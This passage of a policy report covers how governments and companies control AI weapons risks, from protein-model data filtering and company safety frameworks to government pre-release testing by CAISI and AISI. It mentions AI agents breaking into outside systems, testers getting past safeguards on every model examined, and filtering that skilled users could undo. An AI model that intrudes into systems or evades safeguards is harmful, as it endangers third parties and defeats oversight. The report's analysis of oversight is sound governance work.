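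Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach more systematically in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests AI models, trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral data. The models trained without it did worse on viral proteins and about as well on everything else. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. In predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from growing larger as the unfiltered ones did on viral proteins (plausible range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

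The team concluded that someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data could undo the protection. By the rule of thumb, the team's largest model took only about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, around a seventeenth of the revoked American threshold. Even that lower threshold would therefore have missed a model whose performance on viruses depended measurably on its training data.

These experiments measured only predictions on a computer, and making a weapon takes much more than a better prediction. The results support leaving the data out, which has little downside and makes a model less useful for harmful purposes immediately after release, but they do not justify treating an open model as permanently safe because its developer filtered the data.

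### Controlling the data

If the safeguard fails when someone has the right data, one answer is to control the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the *Science* article, gives the details.

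The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The levels above it cover progressively more sensitive virus data, and the highest is for data that links changes in potential pandemic viruses to properties such as how easily they spread. Access requires a managed account at the second level, with proof of identity added at the third, approval of the intended use at the fourth, and advance screening at the fifth. At the top two levels, scientists would bring their own code to a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave it. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way.

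Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Unlike most American research policy, the rules would apply to private laboratories as well as government grantees. Scientists would have a right of appeal, partly because they have complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees controlling access to human genetic data make slow and arbitrary decisions. If Congress did not act, the NIH could start with its own grantees.

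The researchers acknowledge three limits to the plan. It covers only new data, so it would affect future models more than present ones. It also assumes that models need detailed laboratory measurements to gain the most worrying capabilities. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus functions, and if that approach generalises, the levels would need redrawing. Finally, the plan depends on other countries adopting similar rules, because data crosses borders as easily as models do.

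### Controlling access and requiring evaluation

A second approach controls access to the finished tool instead of the data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four levels of risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, explains that a tool at the lowest level, such as one that predicts which proteins interact, would need no checks on its users. For a tool at the highest level, users would have to document their project and show that their institution oversees it. The developer would ideally host the tool online instead of releasing its weights, so it could monitor use and keep the guardrails in place.

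In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of identity checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They doubt that filters on queries or outputs can work in biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Checking the scientist avoids that problem, but it would not stop a trusted person with bad intentions.

Both schemes are voluntary unless a government adopts them, and neither can help once a model is on the internet, so someone has to decide before release which models need restricting. The third proposal is a way to make that decision. Pannu and colleagues want developers to evaluate biological models before deployment for a narrow set of capabilities that could help create something able to start a pandemic in people, animals or plants. They would test for these capabilities rather than knowledge of listed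 pathogens, because lists miss new threats. When they wrote, nobody had published an outside biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures, although more than 100 people in the field had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release.

A legal duty of this kind would have to define which models it covers. A developer knows in advance how much computation a model will use, but may not know what the model can do without running the test that the law might require. Chan and colleagues suggest a better basis than size. They rank biological AI by the combination of what it can do, who can get hold of it and how serious misuse would be, and they stress that the risk depends on context. A regulator could turn that into a short questionnaire on training data, intended functions and release plans, and require full testing only for the few models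 that raise concern. RAND plans a similar calculator that developers could use voluntarily, though it would not certify a model as safe.

### The case for open release

Many scientists will object that restrictions damage the openness that makes these tools valuable. When a model is open, other researchers can check its claims, find its faults and adapt it to diseases that no company would pay to study. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and training data for such reasons. Restrictions also tend to favour rich institutions, which have compliance offices and established reputations, over small laboratories in countries unfamiliar to reviewers.

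A young researcher with a three-year grant also has good practical reasons to post a file online rather than run a hosted service. The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, notes that universities took years to give credit for open software and that most would not recognise a "managed access release" as a comparable achievement. Hosting costs money for as long as the service runs, whereas posting a file costs almost nothing.

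Supporters of controls reply that nearly everything would stay open. NTI wants restrictions only on models that add to biosecurity risks. Offering a model as an online service can even widen access, because users don't need their own expensive hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the data restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. This exception would have to work within days to be useful. They also argue that controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to release models openly.

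The case for some control is that a mistaken release is permanent, while an unnecessary delay sets research back by some months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which is about general-purpose models, proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. This argument justifies a check before release for the few models in the highest risk group, but not for the hundreds of ordinary tools in RAND's survey, where a check would certainly hinder science and add little safety. Even a check limited to the highest risk group will probably fail in universities unless funders pay for the hosting and promotion committees start to give credit for it.

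### How little of this covers chemistry

Almost everything above concerns biology. Of the Global Risk Index's eight categories, only the design of small biomolecules comes close to chemistry. The data levels cover pathogens, and NTI's framework covers biological tools. Pannu and colleagues give lower priority to toxins and other threats that do not spread from person to person, because the harm is self-limiting. That is a reasonable way to use limited testing capacity, but it leaves poisons for someone else to cover. The OPCW's scientific advisers might fill that gap, but they took their own suggestion about testing from biology.

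Computation thresholds are even less useful for specialised models. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a field with many small, varied data sets. In the largest collection of chemistry text, the sets range from fewer than 2,000 training units to 5.8 billion, and the three biggest total about 16 billion. Training a billion-parameter model on all three would take roughly 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the table and a millionth of California's.

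Controls on data would also be harder to design. Toxicity data made the 2022 experiment possible, but drug companies need the same data to keep harmful compounds out of medicines, so restricting it would make medicines less safe, at least in the short term. Access controls make more sense for hosted chemistry tools, but they do not affect a firm that builds its own.

Alampara and colleagues argue that general-purpose models cope better than specialised ones with small, messy data sets. If they are right, much of the future capability in chemistry will come from large chatbots, which the frontier laws do cover, and the gap will be somewhat less serious. However, nobody has assessed specialised chemistry tools as the Global Risk Index did biological ones, so the number that deserve concern is unknown.

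Case A is outside this gap because the company's model is large enough for the frontier laws to apply. In Case B, no law requires the university to test its genome model or check who downloads it, although mandatory evaluation would change that if the model had pandemic-related capabilities. Most of the proposals would not cover the firm in Case C either, because they concern biology or tools that other people can use.

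## What companies have promised to do without a law

Frontier developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. Companies have since made promises to two American presidents, to a summit of governments and to the public. The exact wording matters because a company can promise to test a model without promising to act on the results.

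### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments at President Biden's White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, followed in September. According to the White House announcement for the second group, the companies promised "internal and external security testing" before releasing a system, with independent experts doing part of the work. The announcement gives biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the risks. A longer text from July also called for significant attention to chemical and radiological risks. Neither document mentions explosives.

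The companies also agreed to share information with governments and with each other. The announcement's examples are best practices, attempts to get round safeguards, and technical collaboration, so a company could keep that promise without handing over any test results. The White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". That action came in October 2023 with Biden's order, which required companies to report test results and lasted until January 2025.

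At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China and most of the large American developers, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to define thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

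No other joint commitment has stronger wording, but each company chose its own thresholds, and the text does not name any weapon. If details were too sensitive to publish, companies were to share them with trusted parties, including their home governments, only "as appropriate". Four more companies signed later, but Bengio and colleagues counted only 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

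### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the July 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The Accord followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. It sets out four layers of oversight, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House announced dates for each layer. The table combines the Accord's text with those dates, which Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Stan lists SpaceX where the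 Accord lists xAI.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
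| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer is the most useful for weapons testing because it names both chemical and biological threats, though it leaves out explosives. The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company itself intended. A company that planned only a few light tests on chemistry could pass by carrying them out properly.

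The Accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord gives no government body the right to see them or act on them. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish the audits.

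Company and government figures disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

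The December dates make the Accord easier to check, because after 31 December a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the wording on board oversight is weak. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

### What each framework covers

The joint commitments leave the details to each company's safety framework. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, with four frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February), and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI (July). Companies revise these documents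 often, so the table may not reflect the latest versions.

| Developer | Biology | Chemistry | Explosives | Finding that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Keep or improve filters, access checks and security |
| | | | | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |
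| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Adequate safeguards before release |
| | | | | "Critical": lets experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Safeguards during development too; halt development until the company has defined them |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No | Enough uplift for people with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | An internal body must accept the safety argument before general release |
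| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | "High": significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | No release until the risk falls |
| | | | | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable such a scenario | Stop development |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | Crossing a "yellow line", an early warning | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| | | | | Crossing a "red line" | Suspend development, release or both |

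"Yes" means the framework sets a threshold for that kind of weapon. None of the five frameworks sets one for conventional explosives. A company may still test for them, as Anthropic's advert for an explosives specialist suggests, but its framework has no rule for responding to a bad result.

Anthropic's second threshold covers new chemical weapons as well as biological ones, but a footnote limits it to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, and no chemical attack has killed nearly that many, so a finding about chemistry alone is unlikely ever to cross the threshold.

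All the thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and the company decides what they mean in practice. Anthropic is fairly precise about its second threshold, describing a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and experts of whom there are only hundreds. It measures the model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That fixed baseline prevents a company from arguing that a new model adds little to what last year's model could do. OpenAI uses a similar baseline, the tools available in 2021.

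### Usage policies are a different kind of rule

The companies' usage policies, the terms customers accept, cover explosives. Anthropic's has explicitly banned help with high-yield explosives since 2025, and OpenAI's bans help with both conventional and CBRN weapons. Journalists sometimes cite these bans as evidence that a company has the risk under control.

But a usage policy limits what customers may do with a model. If someone asks for help with a bomb, the company can refuse to answer or close the account. A framework threshold requires the company itself to act when a model turns out to be dangerous, whether or not anyone has misused it yet. A ban on bomb-making therefore doesn't show that the company has tested how much its model could help someone make a bomb. Suppose Anthropic's specialist found that an unreleased model gave expert help with explosives. The usage policy would be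 a good reason to add a filter, but no threshold in the framework would require one or delay the release.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of how long a voluntary promise lasts, because it was one of the first frameworks and made one of the firmest commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment was still there in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels.

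Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The new version also introduced two public documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

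Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

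OpenAI also makes its promises depend on its rivals. Its 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first say publicly that it is doing so and must remain more protective than the other company.

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) accepted the company's premise that competition is the problem, but argued that Anthropic should therefore push harder for rules that bind everyone, and that its efforts "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests". *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) makes a similar point about companies in general,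 arguing that the firms that know most about the problem also have the strongest commercial reasons to avoid a rule that would restrict them more than their rivals.

The collective action argument is a reasonable defence of dropping the pause, which could make a company fall behind its competitors. It is a weak reason for doing less testing or reporting, since a chemistry assessment costs little compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic did not use the argument to justify cutting either. It kept its weapons thresholds, promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, and added the Risk Reports. The February change therefore weakened its weapons commitments less than the headlines suggested, although it removed the promise that the company would stop if those protections proved inadequate.

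Anthropic's policy keeps a conditional version of the pause in an appendix. The company will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind. But both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to speed up AI research. Chemical test results, however alarming, cannot trigger either delay by themselves.

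The company came closer to those conditions in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus, filed on 10 November, that it had met its AI-research threshold based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

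In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei called these steps voluntary and proposed principles for legislation in the same essay, which partly answers GovAI.

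Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, then paused in November. Any critics who expected it never again to slow down to its own disadvantage were wrong. But the pause is little evidence that promises work, because by then the company had no general promise to keep. In April it had clarified on its policy updates page that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026). It is also free to resume, and outsiders cannot require it to finish the safety work first.

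### Changing the rule before applying it

Smaller changes show more about how a company manages its own rules than the widely noticed February rewrite does. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its policy in several minor ways. It had finished some tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of others. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

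In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The following month it found that Mythos 5 did not reach that threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than before.

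There was a plausible reason for each change. On insiders, for example, Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting past the filters, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. The timing also does not prove that the company adjusted a rule to suit a model. But its promises give the public little guarantee, because it can change a threshold weeks before applying it. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, and no outside authority has to agree.

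The Roadmap has a better record when judged by its own goals. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027, by building an automated system. The goal covered both chemical and biological filters, but the bounties used for the comparison tested the biological ones.

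### What makes a promise enforceable

**Publication** is the weakest form of enforcement, though it has some effect. Anthropic's policy includes a log of changes, which lets outsiders trace the history above, and readers' complaints about unclear wording led to the April clarification. About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. An independent expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. A report whose only serious concern was chemistry would not require this expert review.

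A promise can also be part of a contract. A public pledge usually isn't a contract because nobody has given the company anything in return, and the Accord contains no such exchange. A large customer could make the framework part of a contract by writing it into its purchase terms, with a right to cancel or claim damages if the company doesn't follow it. Governments that buy AI services are well placed to do this.

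Consumer-protection law covers some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that violated their own published privacy policies. An AI company that falsely claimed to test its models for chemical weapons risks would take a similar risk. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That is harder with weapons testing than with privacy, because the people most at risk from a chemical attack are usually not the company's customers. The law also doesn't stop a company from openly changing its policy, as Anthropic did, and it is harder to show that a company broke a goal it called "ambitious" than a firm commitment.

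Anthropic's prospectus describes a safety threshold, which puts the company under a form of pressure that did not exist in 2023. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable to investors for false or misleading statements that matter to the value of those shares, so Anthropic has a strong reason to describe the threshold accurately. But investors would sue to recover lost money, and a court could not order the company to run better tests.

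A **statute** can require a company to follow its own framework and punish it for failing to, as California's SB 53 does. This is the strongest existing American option, but it may not cover a company's best-known policy. Anthropic's policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and leaves the company's duties under laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", so the famous document with the history of the pause is probably not the one California would enforce. A company can also weaken its enforceable framework without violating SB 53, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

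### How much to leave to the companies

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can change them quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and no legislature could revise a law that often. The companies also employ the people who know how to test these models, and a regulator that wrote detailed chemistry tests by itself would probably write bad ones. Company frameworks have already served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2025, before any American law required a framework, several developers added safeguards because their weapons tests were inconclusive.

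The best argument against voluntary rules is that the company judges itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on comparisons with its rivals. Sofi points out that a company can dismiss the specialists who run its tests or overrule them for commercial reasons. The pressure is greatest when a test goes badly, because the company then has the most to lose by following the rule. Voluntary rules also don't restrain a developer that makes no promises, so a user turned away by one company may find another that is less careful.

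These arguments apply to different decisions. Companies should keep most of the responsibility for designing tests, where their expertise matters and methods change every few months. There is much less reason to let them decide whether to share an alarming result or delay a release because of it. Governments could acquire any knowledge of chemistry those decisions require, and some already test models by agreement with the developers. The Accord and most of the frameworks leave both decisions to the companies.

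In Case A, the company's framework probably commits it to test for chemical weapons and to add safeguards after a bad result, but not to test for explosives or to show anyone the findings. The company can also rewrite the framework. The university in Case B and the small firm in Case C have most likely promised nothing, because none of these commitments was written for them.

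## Government testing by agreement

Several frontier developers let government testers examine new models before the public can use them, an arrangement called pre-release access. No law in the United States or Britain requires this, so officials there see what the companies agree to show them. The EU's AI Office can compel access to models on the EU market.

### CAISI and its agreements

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, created after President Biden's 2023 order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and this autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). All its agreements predate the latest name.

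Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions and contains little that either side could enforce in court.

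NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI deals continued under updated memoranda.

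Lutnick directed CAISI to run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The July 2025 Action Plan is broader. As the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) summarises it, CAISI should lead the evaluation of threats involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or explosive weapons". None of the frontier laws or company frameworks names explosives in this way. But the plan is a statement of policy and doesn't oblige any company to submit a model for an explosives test.

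CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI can draw on specialists elsewhere in government through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories among the founding members. The taskforce's subjects include chemical and biological security, so CAISI can take an alarming result to people who work on those threats.

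### A chemistry test the government asked for

Public evidence of CAISI's work on chemistry is recent. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI under a joint research agreement. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

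Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could serve a good or bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Many recognised a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. The researchers found no pattern of more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

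DualChem helps with the shortage of automated chemistry tests, which even Anthropic's September assessment lacked. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, which a question set can't measure directly. DualChem's finding about refusals is probably more useful, and suggests that developers have not taught their models to weigh chemical risks consistently.

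### Little money and less publishing

FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two. IFP, a think tank that wants more resources for CAISI, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. At the top salary in OpenAI's March advert, paying about 22 specialists would use up the $10 million, with no money left for computers.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days in April. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

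A House committee advanced a bill in June that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Without a statute, a commerce secretary can rewrite CAISI's remit, as Lutnick did in 2025.

The public now learns less from CAISI than it did at the start of the year. In June the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the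 US center for AI safety* (2026) that by 8 November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

Some secrecy is sensible for weapons tests. But CAISI could announce that it had tested a model on chemistry, and whether the developer had fixed the problems, without revealing test questions or other dangerous information. If it discloses neither, outsiders cannot tell a thorough assessment from none at all.

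### Britain's AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science ministry. Ministers created it in 2023 without a statute, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to ABC News.

AISI's access extends to some of the most sensitive models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a story about the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos, reports that the agency's British counterparts said in April 2026 that they could use the model through AISI. AISI therefore tests models and also lets British security agencies use them. This gives the companies another reason to cooperate, since a government that depends on a model for its own defence is a valuable customer.

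AISI has also published more about weapons-related abilities than CAISI has. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined results from more than two years of testing. Models first matched AISI's PhD-level baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and had since far exceeded it. In one study, novices with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task. The study tested only planning, and the advantage may shrink in the lab, as it did in Hong's study.

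According to the same report, AISI's testers got past the safeguards on every system they examined. For one type of biological misuse, however, the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. AISI did not name the models in its main comparisons, so readers can tell that the field is improving but not which company is lagging.

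The lack of a statute makes little difference while companies want AISI's help. But if a developer declined to hand over a model, or released one against AISI's advice, AISI could only object.

### How the nuclear laboratories handle secrets

Nuclear weapons pose a special problem for testers. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out without government help. A company can't easily check its model's answers about weapon design because it doesn't have the correct ones and could produce classified information by trying to write them.

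The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, knows the correct answers and has staff with security clearances. From 2024 Anthropic gave it access to Claude models in a classified environment. NNSA experts then prepared a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and Anthropic built a filter from the list. The company tested the filter on artificial conversations, because the government could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats. In preliminary tests announced in August 2025, the filter distinguished harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. Anthropic deployed it on real traffic.

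This arrangement is also promising for chemistry and explosives. The government keeps the sensitive knowledge, and the company gets something it can build into a product. The laboratories also have relevant staff. Lawrence Livermore, for example, does research on high explosives and has a laboratory that the OPCW has designated to analyse chemical samples.

A similar arrangement would be harder to run for chemistry. Few people have an innocent reason to ask detailed questions about nuclear weapon design, but thousands of chemists ask about toxic compounds every day, so a filter of the same accuracy would interrupt far more legitimate work. Chemistry also has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule, so companies can lawfully write many of their own tests and are under no pressure to work with the laboratories. Outsiders have to take the results on trust, because only the company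 and the government can see how the filter was judged.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added another route, led by the security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access.

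A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Developers hand over their models voluntarily but can't refuse the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the decision rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objected that no outside expert can catch a mistake because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it.

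The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that posed only chemical dangers, however severe, would not be a covered frontier model. The order does not contain the words "chemical" or "biological", or refer to explosives.

The most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at many technical subjects, so one that gives expert help with chemistry will often be good at hacking too, and the NSA may well designate it. But the order does not direct anyone to test its chemistry abilities afterwards. A specialised molecule generator can't hack, so it would never qualify for designation.

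Under the order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but public release could come later than the release to partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for question sets and several rounds of expert probing, but too short for an eight-week laboratory study like Hong's.

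The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from turning the framework into a licensing requirement, but it doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

### What became of the framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. An official said unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

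On 4 August officials briefed a group of companies on the document. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement, and that smaller laboratories that still lacked the details were unhappy.

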